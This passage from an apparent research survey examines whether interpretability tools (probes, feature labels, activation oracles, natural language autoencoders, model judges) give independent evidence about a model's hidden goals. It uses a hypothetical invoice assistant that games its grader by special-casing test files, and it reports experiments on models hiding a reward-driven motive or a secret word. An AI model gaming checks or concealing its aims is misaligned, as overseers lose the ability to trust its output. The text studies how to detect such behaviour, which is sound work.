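| Who supplies the examples? | Researchers, or a language model that writes or sorts texts | A large body of text | A large body of text, often with a language model's summaries or answers |
| Who chooses the words? | The researcher who names the contrast | A language model that summarises passages | The verbalizer, after training on those summaries or answers |
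| Who checks the output? | Held-out examples from the same set | A language model that predicts activity from the label | A reconstructor, or a language model that compares claims with the text |
| Who decides whether it supports the claim about the grader? | A person or a language model | A person or a language model | A person or a language model |

Sharing a source does little harm when the source is reliable. Language models are good at recognising legal clauses, so a label writer and a verbalizer that both learned their wording from Claude can still corroborate each other about a contract. The label "aims to satisfy its grader" is harder to corroborate because it interprets behaviour, and a language model may tend to read that motive into any code that mentions tests.

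### Explainers trained on feature labels

Some researchers train a language model to explain a feature from its direction alone. The model learns what to write from feature labels, so it isn't an independent check on them, even though the label writer works from different input, the texts that activate the feature.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, built such an explainer for Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted a feature's direction into a copy of the model in place of a word, asked what kinds of input activate the feature, and trained the copy to answer with the Neuronpedia label. They then tested the explainer on 1,550 held-out features, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini to compare each answer with the Neuronpedia label. The explainer averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 40 for an untrained copy and 59 for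 reusing the label of the most similar training feature.

Li and colleagues also scored the answers with a simulator, which tests an answer against the feature's real activity rather than another label. But they had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too. On this measure the explainer scored 45, slightly above the 43 for the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on.

Li and colleagues read 100 answers that the judge had scored zero and found that only about 27% were plain mistakes by the explainer. In 43.5% the Neuronpedia label was poor, in 11% the judge was wrong, and the rest involved features too rarely active to describe well. For example, one feature responded to phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts, but its label described technical terms about computation.

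An explainer doesn't copy every mistake in its training labels. It can't learn to predict an accidental mistake, because the mistake has no connection with the feature's direction. But if the label writer habitually makes the same mistake, such as calling every feature that responds to test code "attempts to pass the check", the explainer will learn it, because the pattern is predictable from the directions. Agreement between the explainer and the labels is therefore some evidence against accidental labelling mistakes, but almost none against habitual ones.

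*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers for Google's Gemma 3 models, again on Neuronpedia labels. A language model first filtered the labels for coherence, specificity and support from the example texts. Another language-model judge decided whether the explainer's answers agreed with the labels on three sets of unseen features. Before training, the largest model's answers matched the labels on 1% to 3% of features. After 1,500 training examples they matched on 36%, 74% and 41% of features in the three sets, and after 48,000 on 52%, 81% and 56%.

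An agreement rate that rises this much after 1,500 examples largely measures how well the explainer has learned the labels' vocabulary and level of detail. But the labels can't be arbitrary, because an explainer couldn't learn to predict arbitrary labels for unseen features. Agreement was still between 57% and 66% on features from a separately trained SAE at the same layer. Meng and colleagues point out that agreement with a reference label doesn't show that an explanation is correct, and that their method may inherit errors from the labels.

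### Does a model explain itself better than another model can?

Li and colleagues also tested the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. If a model had privileged access to its own internals, its self-explanations might supply evidence that no outside method could. The table below shows how their explainers for Llama-3.1-8B scored. The last column uses the simulator on whole activations, which have no Neuronpedia labels.

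| Explainer | Match with Neuronpedia labels | Simulator score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier release | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map fitted in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without one | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba | 70.3 | 21.1 |

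Llama-3.1-8B explained itself clearly better than the Qwen model did, and better than a model from its own family with nearly nine times as many parameters. It didn't beat closely related models. Llama-3-8B, which has different weights, explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did.

Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer's performance depends on how similar its activations are to those of the model it explains. The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter model support this. That model uses longer vectors, so it needs a linear map to take in the smaller model's activations. When the researchers fitted the map in advance to align the two models' activations, the score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. The explainer seems to do better when the vectors are arranged like its own.

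Meng and colleagues found something similar when they fitted a linear adapter on ordinary text, without any labels, to convert directions from smaller Gemma models into the layout of the 27-billion-parameter one. Through the adapter, the large model explained the features of the 1-billion-parameter model slightly better than that model's own explainer did. It did 5 to 7 points worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's own explainer on each set of features. These models all come from one family and share a tokenizer, so the result may not extend to unrelated models.

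Li and colleagues' better evidence for privileged access comes from tasks where no language model wrote the target answers. In one task, they replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with activations from a different prompt and recorded whether and how the output changed. An explainer built from Qwen3-8B predicted the outcome exactly in 64% of cases, and one built from Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54%. In another task, they added a hint to multiple-choice questions and asked the explainers how the answer would change without it. The Qwen explainer scored 83% and the Llama explainer 58%. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 5% on the first task and 9% on the second.

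These results are harder to explain by shared labels, but they may not depend on access to the model's internals either. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen3-8B has roughly the same knowledge as the original and is swayed by the same hints, so it could do well by answering the question itself with and without the hint. A closely related model might do equally well this way, but the main comparison did not include one.

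Privileged access would improve accuracy, but corroboration depends on whether the methods' errors are independent. A copy of the invoice assistant may read the assistant's activations better than an unrelated model would and still be unable to express some of what they contain. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies fine-tuned oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can turn into the right answer. If the assistant has learned not to talk about its grader, a verbalizer built from it could start out with the same tendency.

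### How a natural language autoencoder learns its words

Natural language autoencoders seem to avoid borrowed labels, because their main training objective contains none. If $z$ is the verbalizer's text for activation $h$, and $R(z)$ is the vector that the reconstructor produces from it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each description gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to $h$. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions by ordinary regression.

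This objective does not require $z$ to be true or even readable. When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word, and it produced nonsense. Some early runs ended in garbled text while the reconstruction improved.

They therefore added an earlier stage. They cut texts off at random points, took the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage alone, the pair explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. During the later stage, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from how it wrote at the start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that the descriptions stay in fluent English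 because of the summaries and the penalty. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which works with Qwen3-8B, still begins with a supervised stage of this kind.

The instructions asked Claude for more than a summary. It had to give the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and say what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "deliberately leads the witness" and "inevitably introduces unknown biases into the bottleneck". To limit these biases, they used about 95% ordinary text, which has no assistant whose motives Claude might guess at. They say they did not study the matter carefully. The developers of the invoice assistant are interested in an assistant's reply that may have a motive behind it, which is the case this precaution is meant to avoid.

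Paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The reconstructor must be using something close to the ordinary meaning of the text, not a private code in the choice of words. The descriptions could still be false, since paraphrase and translation preserve the meaning of false sentences too.

### Carthage and the false summaries

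In 2026 researchers tested how much the starting summaries matter by using Anthropic's released code to train natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They changed only the summaries, which Claude wrote. The comparison version, with normal summaries, explained 0.70 of the variance.

They began by adding the same sentence to every summary, a call to destroy Carthage in the manner of the Roman senator Cato. After the supervised stage the verbalizer repeated it, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of the 780 steps of reinforcement learning. Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into each summary, through devices such as metaphors about merchants, so that it would be harder to remove. After 100 steps 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps 0.6% did. At the end 2 in 1,000 mentioned it, one of them in a reference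 to Carthage College, and none expressed affection for the city.

Descriptions have a length limit, so remarks that don't help the reconstructor take room from useful words. Reinforcement learning therefore removes a bias that is the same for every text.

In the last experiment, Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Some of what it wrote was still true, and it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. After training, the researchers ran both verbalizers on 1,000 new texts. They had Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions into claims and score how true each claim was of the text, which they call plausibility.

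| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the supervised stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer that started on false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the other one, while 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a description is true. The researchers suggest that the few true words, especially the quotation of the last token, may carry most of the information that the reconstructor needs. A version trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that token, reached 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

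That second possibility matters most for goal readings. Suppose that Claude's summaries tend to describe any text about software tests as the work of a writer trying to please a checker. Unlike praise of Carthage, this description appears only with some texts, so it helps the reconstructor recognise activations from conversations about tests, and training does not penalise it. The invoice assistant's verbalizer might then produce "written to look correct to whoever checks it" because of what Claude once wrote about similar texts, whatever the assistant's aim.

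A Claude model judged the plausibility of descriptions that began as imitations of Claude. If it favoured its own family's style, that would have raised the pass rate of the verbalizer that started on normal summaries, so the bias can't explain why that rate was as low as 7.6%. It might explain part of the gap between 7.6% and 0.7%. The reconstruction figures don't depend on a judge. "Plausible" here means true of the text, which is only a proxy for being true of the model's internal state.

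The size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems. Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration, and claims about themes from a frontier model's verbalizer are much more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their descriptions became more informative during training, while plausibility on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21% to 7.6%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that reconstruction improved while the descriptions' success at revealing implanted behaviours declined or fluctuated, and attributes much of the reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt". It is still unclear how these results scale with model size, but the objective has no term for truth at any size.

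### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers who doubt a single language-model judge can use several and trust their consensus, which again assumes that their errors are independent.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving each of five openly available models two styles of prompt. Each judge picked the better response from pairs for which the better one was already known. On the 1,133 pairs that all ten judged, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. By the formula for the effective number of methods, ten judges with that correlation count as about 3.5 independent ones.

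More capable judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, was right 91% to 93% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56. That makes the panel equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases, both are wrong on 0.64% of cases when their errors are independent, but on about 4.8% when the correlation is 0.56. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because the correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

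Hossain and colleagues tested judgements about which response is better. The correlation could be higher or lower for judgements about whether a sentence describes a goal. It seems unlikely to be zero, because models that learned from similar text probably have similar ideas about what a reply written for a grader looks like. The label writer, the judge and the model that produced the verbalizer's starting summaries may all share these ideas.

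### Label scores that depend on the pipeline

A high score for a feature label can settle its disagreement with a verbalizer only if the score is stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this by scoring about 250 features in each of two models with four methods, including simulation, detection and fuzzing. They varied the body of text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels, and the wording of the labels. For each variation, they computed the share of the differences in score that comes from lasting differences between features. This share is near 1 if features keep their scores and near 0 if the variation reshuffles them.

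Rewording a label hardly affected simulation and detection, with values between 0.82 and 0.93. Drawing a new random set of examples from the same body of text had a much larger effect, lowering the values for those two methods to between −0.05 and 0.18. The ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, except under fuzzing, which was unreliable in other ways. On every scoring method, these four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the design of the SAE did. In simulation on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%.

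Some of this instability is legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on a collection of code. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, where that explanation is weak. Average scores across many features were much steadier, so a paper can report a respectable mean even when the ranking of individual features is close to random.

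Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the label texts stayed similar across conditions even when the scores changed a lot. Developers who compare the wording of labels from different runs might mistake this agreement for reliability. In the invoice case, each run could produce nearly the same label, "overstated claims of success", but that label could predict the feature's activity well on one draw of examples and poorly on the next. Scoring on several draws would reveal this noise but require more compute, and it would not correct a mistake shared by the label writer and the scorer.

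### Remedies

One way to remove a shared label writer is to score features without labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, adapts existing scoring methods to assess a feature without a written explanation, and compares the results with human evaluations. A poor label then can't make a good feature look bad. Developers can use the score to judge whether a feature is coherent, but somebody still has to describe what the feature stands for before it can count for or against an interpretation of the model's goals.

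For oracles, developers can restrict the answer to a fixed set of options and compare the probabilities the oracle assigns to them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this recovers part of the confidence signal missing from free-text answers. In an earlier safety test, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Fixed options also remove the need for a judge to interpret the answer. However, the developers now choose all the words, and an option like "satisfying the grader" may bias the oracle in the same way as a leading question. Asking the oracle repeatedly and keeping only the frequent answers doesn't make the evidence more independent either, because all the answers come from one instrument.

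Judges are easier to improve. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing them on a small set of trusted examples with known answers, which shows how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Mixing frontier and weaker models also made the panel more independent, since errors in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of three frontier judges from different companies was more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so more independence didn't bring better verdicts. For goal readings, trusted examples are harder to get because somebody has to know the model's goal, and model organisms are the obvious source.

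*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim in an explanation is true of the activation and grounded in it. It uses a freshly fitted linear probe as a second reader of the activation, alongside the reconstructor that trained with the verbalizer. The reconstructor may have learned to decode the verbalizer's regular falsehoods, which a fresh probe has not been trained to do. How much independence the probe adds depends on where its examples come from. If Claude sorted them and also wrote the verbalizer's starting summaries, the probe and the reconstructor still have a source in common.

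Experiments on the model's behaviour come closest to avoiding a shared source of labels, because the outcome doesn't come from a labeller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that said even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the verbalizer's description of the model's activation at one token of the prompt and changed the word "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. If the description had been a stock phrase unconnected to the model's state, editing it should not have changed the answers in the predicted direction.

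The test has its own weaknesses. Small changes to the prompt could shift how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

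## Can the input text alone produce the agreement?

Even if the developers of the invoice assistant gave each method its own source of labels, the methods could still agree for a reason unrelated to the assistant's goals, because all three use activations from the same transcript. A method that detected only the transcript's topic would give an answer close to "grader" whatever the assistant's goals were.

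### How the topic gets into each method

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so its activations contain a lot of information about that text. If a probe's positive and negative examples differ in topic or wording as well as in the concept of interest, the probe picks up those differences too. Suppose the first entry of an activation rises with the aim of satisfying a grader, and the second rises with talk of tests. In the developers' 200 pairs, the transcripts where the code games a check average $(1, 3)$ and the honest ones average $(0, 1)$. The second entry differs because code can game a check only where there is one, and those transcripts talk about it. The mean-difference direction is then $(1, 2)$. The two averages score 7 and 2 along it, so the threshold halfway between them is 4.5.

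An honest assistant writing tests for a user has activation $(0, 3)$ and scores 6, so the probe outputs yes. An assistant that has the aim, but is in a conversation that barely mentions tests, has activation $(1, 1)$ and scores 3, so the probe outputs no. Evaluating the probe on held-out pairs from the same set would not reveal the fault, because the topic separates those pairs too.

Feature labels reflect the input text by design, since the label writer sees only the texts that activate the feature. The label "Unit tests and assertions" clearly names a topic. "Overstated claims of success" sounds more like a motive, but the feature might be just as active on a code review that complains about someone else's overstated claims.

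Training rewards a natural language autoencoder for accurately summarizing the preceding text, because such a summary helps it rebuild the activation. Activation oracles are trained more directly to recover text, since about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples for the published oracles ask for the words before or after a position in a document. The assistant needs no such training for its self-report because it can see the transcript.

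The standard control is a text-only baseline, in which a person or language model sees the transcript but not the activations. If this reader answers as well as one who also has the method's output, the activations added nothing, although the method's answers may still be correct.

### What activations add to a transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran the largest test of this kind on natural behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts. An investigating agent then edits the prompt, samples 30 new replies for each edit and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in one of 30 after the agent renamed the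 parameters a and b.

For each edit, the researchers took the claim that it changes the behaviour, and counted the claim as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE with labelled features. The table shows the chance that each predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one, over 1,294 claims about Gemma.

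| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B. It also didn't change with more calls, more tokens per call, or an overnight run in which another Claude model tried to improve the prompts and settings. The experiment did not include probes, which would have needed a labelled dataset for every claim.

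The predictors did use the tools. Access to one changed between 8% and 16% of Opus's answers, and some of the changes were improvements. In one case, Gemma had explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The autoencoder's descriptions repeated that phrase on every token of the explanation without mentioning decompilers, which correctly suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. In another case, Gemma filled in a missing channel name with "xqc", a well-known streamer. The descriptions were about famous streamers, which fit the text, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. Gemma had in fact copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt.

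Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the autoencoder's descriptions for clues that an edit would matter, to see why the tools added so little. It found at least one clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so a clue taken alone has a Bayes factor of 0.47/0.30, or about 1.6. The transcript already contained most of that information, so adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by only 0.001. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims.

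Karvonen's group also reexamined the four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a natural language autoencoder to find the cause of a behaviour, including Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian. The group described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, for their five best guesses. For the Russian replies, Opus 4.1 ranked the published cause, faulty training data, first in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. In every case, both models put the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. People who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, if a model can guess a cause without any activations, a verbalizer could also produce it without reading the activations well.

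Self-explanations did no better against the baseline. Karvonen's group trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved a lot, but on new investigations they only came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from identical data to predict their own and each other's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower setting, where hints were added to questions. Karvonen's group isn't sure why the results differ, but suggests that the effect may be fragile or may need more training data to appear across a broad mix of behaviours.

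### How far the result extends

One of the CHIVE paper's authors offers a reasonable defense of the tools in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post that presents the results. He calls the experiment a fair test that lowered his confidence in the tools, but not a test of their strongest use. Every cause in CHIVE can be removed by editing the prompt, so reading the prompt carefully is a good strategy. He expects more from the tools where experiments on the prompt are hard. For example, a model might refrain from harm because it silently suspects a test, and it is difficult to write a realistic scenario that offers a real opportunity to do serious harm.

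The tools have also helped with models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned to hide something. The hidden content, such as the secret word that an activation oracle could name, often appears in the activations but not in the prompt, so someone reading the transcript would be unlikely to find it. This suggests that, for the invoice assistant, agreement between the verbalizer and the probe would be harder to attribute to the text if the verbalizer mentioned a specific fact about the training grader that was absent from the conversation. The phrase "whoever checks it" is weaker evidence because anyone might write it after reading the transcript.

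CHIVE doesn't settle whether the assistant's aim is more like a secret word or a misleading parameter name. The post notes that the behaviours in Anthropic's system cards (its published safety reports on new models), such as writing code to fool a grader, are often more sophisticated than those in CHIVE and may have clearer internal representations. It also acknowledges that most case studies in those reports have no transcript-only reference. Without one, nobody can tell how much of a goal reading came from the activations.

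### Oracles that reconstruct the text

Activation oracles fail in a more specific way, which researchers call text inversion. An oracle recovers the words near an activation and answers from them, as any reader of the text could. In 2026, researchers tested the published oracle for Qwen3-32B on safety-relevant questions and designed several experiments to expose text inversion.

In one test, they gave the model arithmetic problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. They collected 54 neutral fragments of its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and took the activations for each fragment after both kinds of prompt, so that only the preceding context differed. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where nothing was. However,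 the activations on such bland fragments may not contain the relevant information. A probe on the same activations could have checked this.

In another experiment, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained. They also edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would change course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it was reading.

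The oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. The researchers used it to investigate whether Qwen was hiding information about censored subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle gave useful answers, but it is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen and learned the same facts in training. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

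The oracle's many vague answers add to the problem because they are easy to match with results from other methods. For example, the statement that the assistant is "considering whether its solution is correct" is consistent with a positive result from a probe for gaming the grader, but it describes an honest programmer equally well.

The oracle can sometimes use information beyond the text, at least when the change to the activations is artificial and the concept is simple. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, in an amount so small that the text barely changed. The oracle detected this change, but a language model reading the text did not.

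Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to repair these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They replaced the old training questions, which often asked about details of a prompt. To create the new ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also fed the oracle several layers at once, trained it on the model's own reasoning and injected the activations more strongly. On their new benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions produced the largest single gain. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so most of the vagueness remains.

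They describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial. They say that in many settings a person can reach the oracle's conclusion by reading the model's reasoning.

Bauer's group also argues that the earlier tests understated the original oracles' ability, because oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one task about whether a user's opinion had swayed the model, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it ranked a swayed case above an unswayed one 83% of the time. This is a good reason to use rankings, but it doesn't explain the earlier result on a similar task, which was 0.60 even with a ranking measure. The two groups used different test sets, and the earlier one had only 20 prompts, so the oracle's ability on this task remains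 uncertain.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network with random weights cannot have goals, so if its SAE features receive sensible labels, those labels must come from the text and the network's architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to each trained model, to versions with randomised weights, and to a control that received fresh random noise in place of every input token, so that its activations had no stable connection with the text.

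A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then tried to identify from each label which words had activated the feature. In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the models grew.

In random networks, features mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, the features of later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that an SAE's features may accurately describe a random network, since such a network preserves much of the structure of its input.

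The developers of the invoice assistant can use this difference to interpret a feature that agrees with a verbalizer. If the feature responds only to the word "assert", it could come from an untrained network, so the agreement is only about vocabulary. If it responds to varied descriptions of checking and approval, it probably reflects something the model learned, though that may be a topic rather than a goal.

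Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one baseline, they chose every feature direction at random and kept it fixed during training. In a second, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, training could change each direction but had to keep its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

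On Gemma-2-2B, the labels of soft-frozen features scored 0.88 and those of an ordinary SAE scored 0.90. The soft-frozen SAE also did as well or better in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. But soft-frozen features are not very random, because they have plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a perpendicular one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

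The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and their results were more mixed. At one setting, they explained 0.58 and 0.60 of the variance in the activations, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE. With frozen directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. Training clearly improves these scores. But when the task was to find the single feature that best detects a given concept, an SAE with frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as an ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to size, since among 73,728 features some will match almost any concept by chance.

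That benchmark may also be too noisy to show a small advantage. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on one unchanged SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be meaningfully different. A version with 113 datasets instead of five gave far more consistent scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. If the invoice assistant's developers search tens of thousands of features for one that matches the probe's result, they will probably find one, so they should choose the features before they look at the result.

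### Where a feature is active and what it does

A label can describe the activating texts correctly and still mislead about the model's behaviour. Researchers usually check by steering, which means adding a multiple $c$ of the feature's direction $\hat{w}$ to each activation while the model writes:

$$h' = h + c\,\hat{w}$$

Steering tests typically try one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength over a wide range in both directions. Their clearest case is a feature in Gemma-2-2B labeled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison", which is active on passages where the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings. When they steered against the feature at a moderate strength, disclaimers fell from 97% of replies to 61%, much as one would expect from the label. But the model also used a collective "we"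 in every reply, up from 6% before steering, which the label gave no reason to expect. The replies were still fluent by every measure the researchers used.

A similar feature in a small Qwen model gave weaker evidence. Steering it replaced most of the model's disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They attribute this to the model, whose text had already broken down at the steering strengths where a switch might appear. The steering evidence for this effect therefore rests mainly on one feature in one other small model.

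Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work in which features that scored well as descriptions of their inputs rarely scored well as descriptions of their effects. They also found a feature whose influence on philosophical vocabulary rose fairly steadily with steering strength, so one steering run would have described it adequately. Some labels are right about effects, but the texts used to write the labels can't show which ones.

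Turning up the feature "unit tests and assertions" might make the invoice assistant special-case the test file, or it might make the assistant write more thorough tests, which users would welcome. The label would be the same in both cases, and it would agree equally well with a verbalizer's summary of the conversation.

### Comparing agreement with a text reader

The text-only baseline can be used for agreement between methods as well as for single methods. The developers can give a reader the same transcripts, ask the same yes-or-no question about the grader, and compare how often the methods agree with each other to how often they agree with the reader.

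Suppose 100 of 200 transcripts are about testing, and the reader returns a yes on exactly those 100. The probe and the verbalizer each return a yes on 90 of the testing transcripts and 10 of the others, and within each group their mistakes are unrelated. The two methods then agree on 82% of all transcripts, while two unrelated methods that each returned a yes half the time would agree on only 50%. Each method agrees with the reader more often, on 90%. Within the testing transcripts, two unrelated methods that each return a yes 90% of the time would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, the same rate as the probe and the verbalizer. The same holds for the other transcripts, so the topic accounts for all of the agreement beyond chance.

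Now suppose that the probe and the verbalizer disagree with the reader on the same 20 transcripts. Their agreement with each other rises to 100%, and the topic can't explain the extra 18 percentage points. Those 20 transcripts are the ones to study, because either the activations contain something about the model that the reader could not see, or the text contains a cue that the reader missed and both methods detected.

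The same idea gives the right Bayes factor for a further yes. If $T$ stands for what the reader concluded from the transcript, the factor is

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid H, T)}{P(\text{yes} \mid \neg H, T)}$$

A method might return a yes four times as often on assistants with the aim as on assistants without it, yet add almost no evidence once the developers have read the transcript. For example, if it returns a yes on 95% of test-heavy transcripts from assistants with the aim and 85% of those from assistants without it, a yes on such a transcript is only about 1.1 times as likely when the assistant has the aim.

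A weak reader makes the methods look better than they are in this comparison, so the developers should use the strongest model available and show it all the text that the activations could reflect, including any system prompt. A strong reader can also be right about the aim, because the assistant's code recognised only the invoices in the test file, which is real evidence about its aims. When the methods agree with such a reader, the inferred goal may well be correct, but the developers had most of the evidence for it before they looked inside the model.

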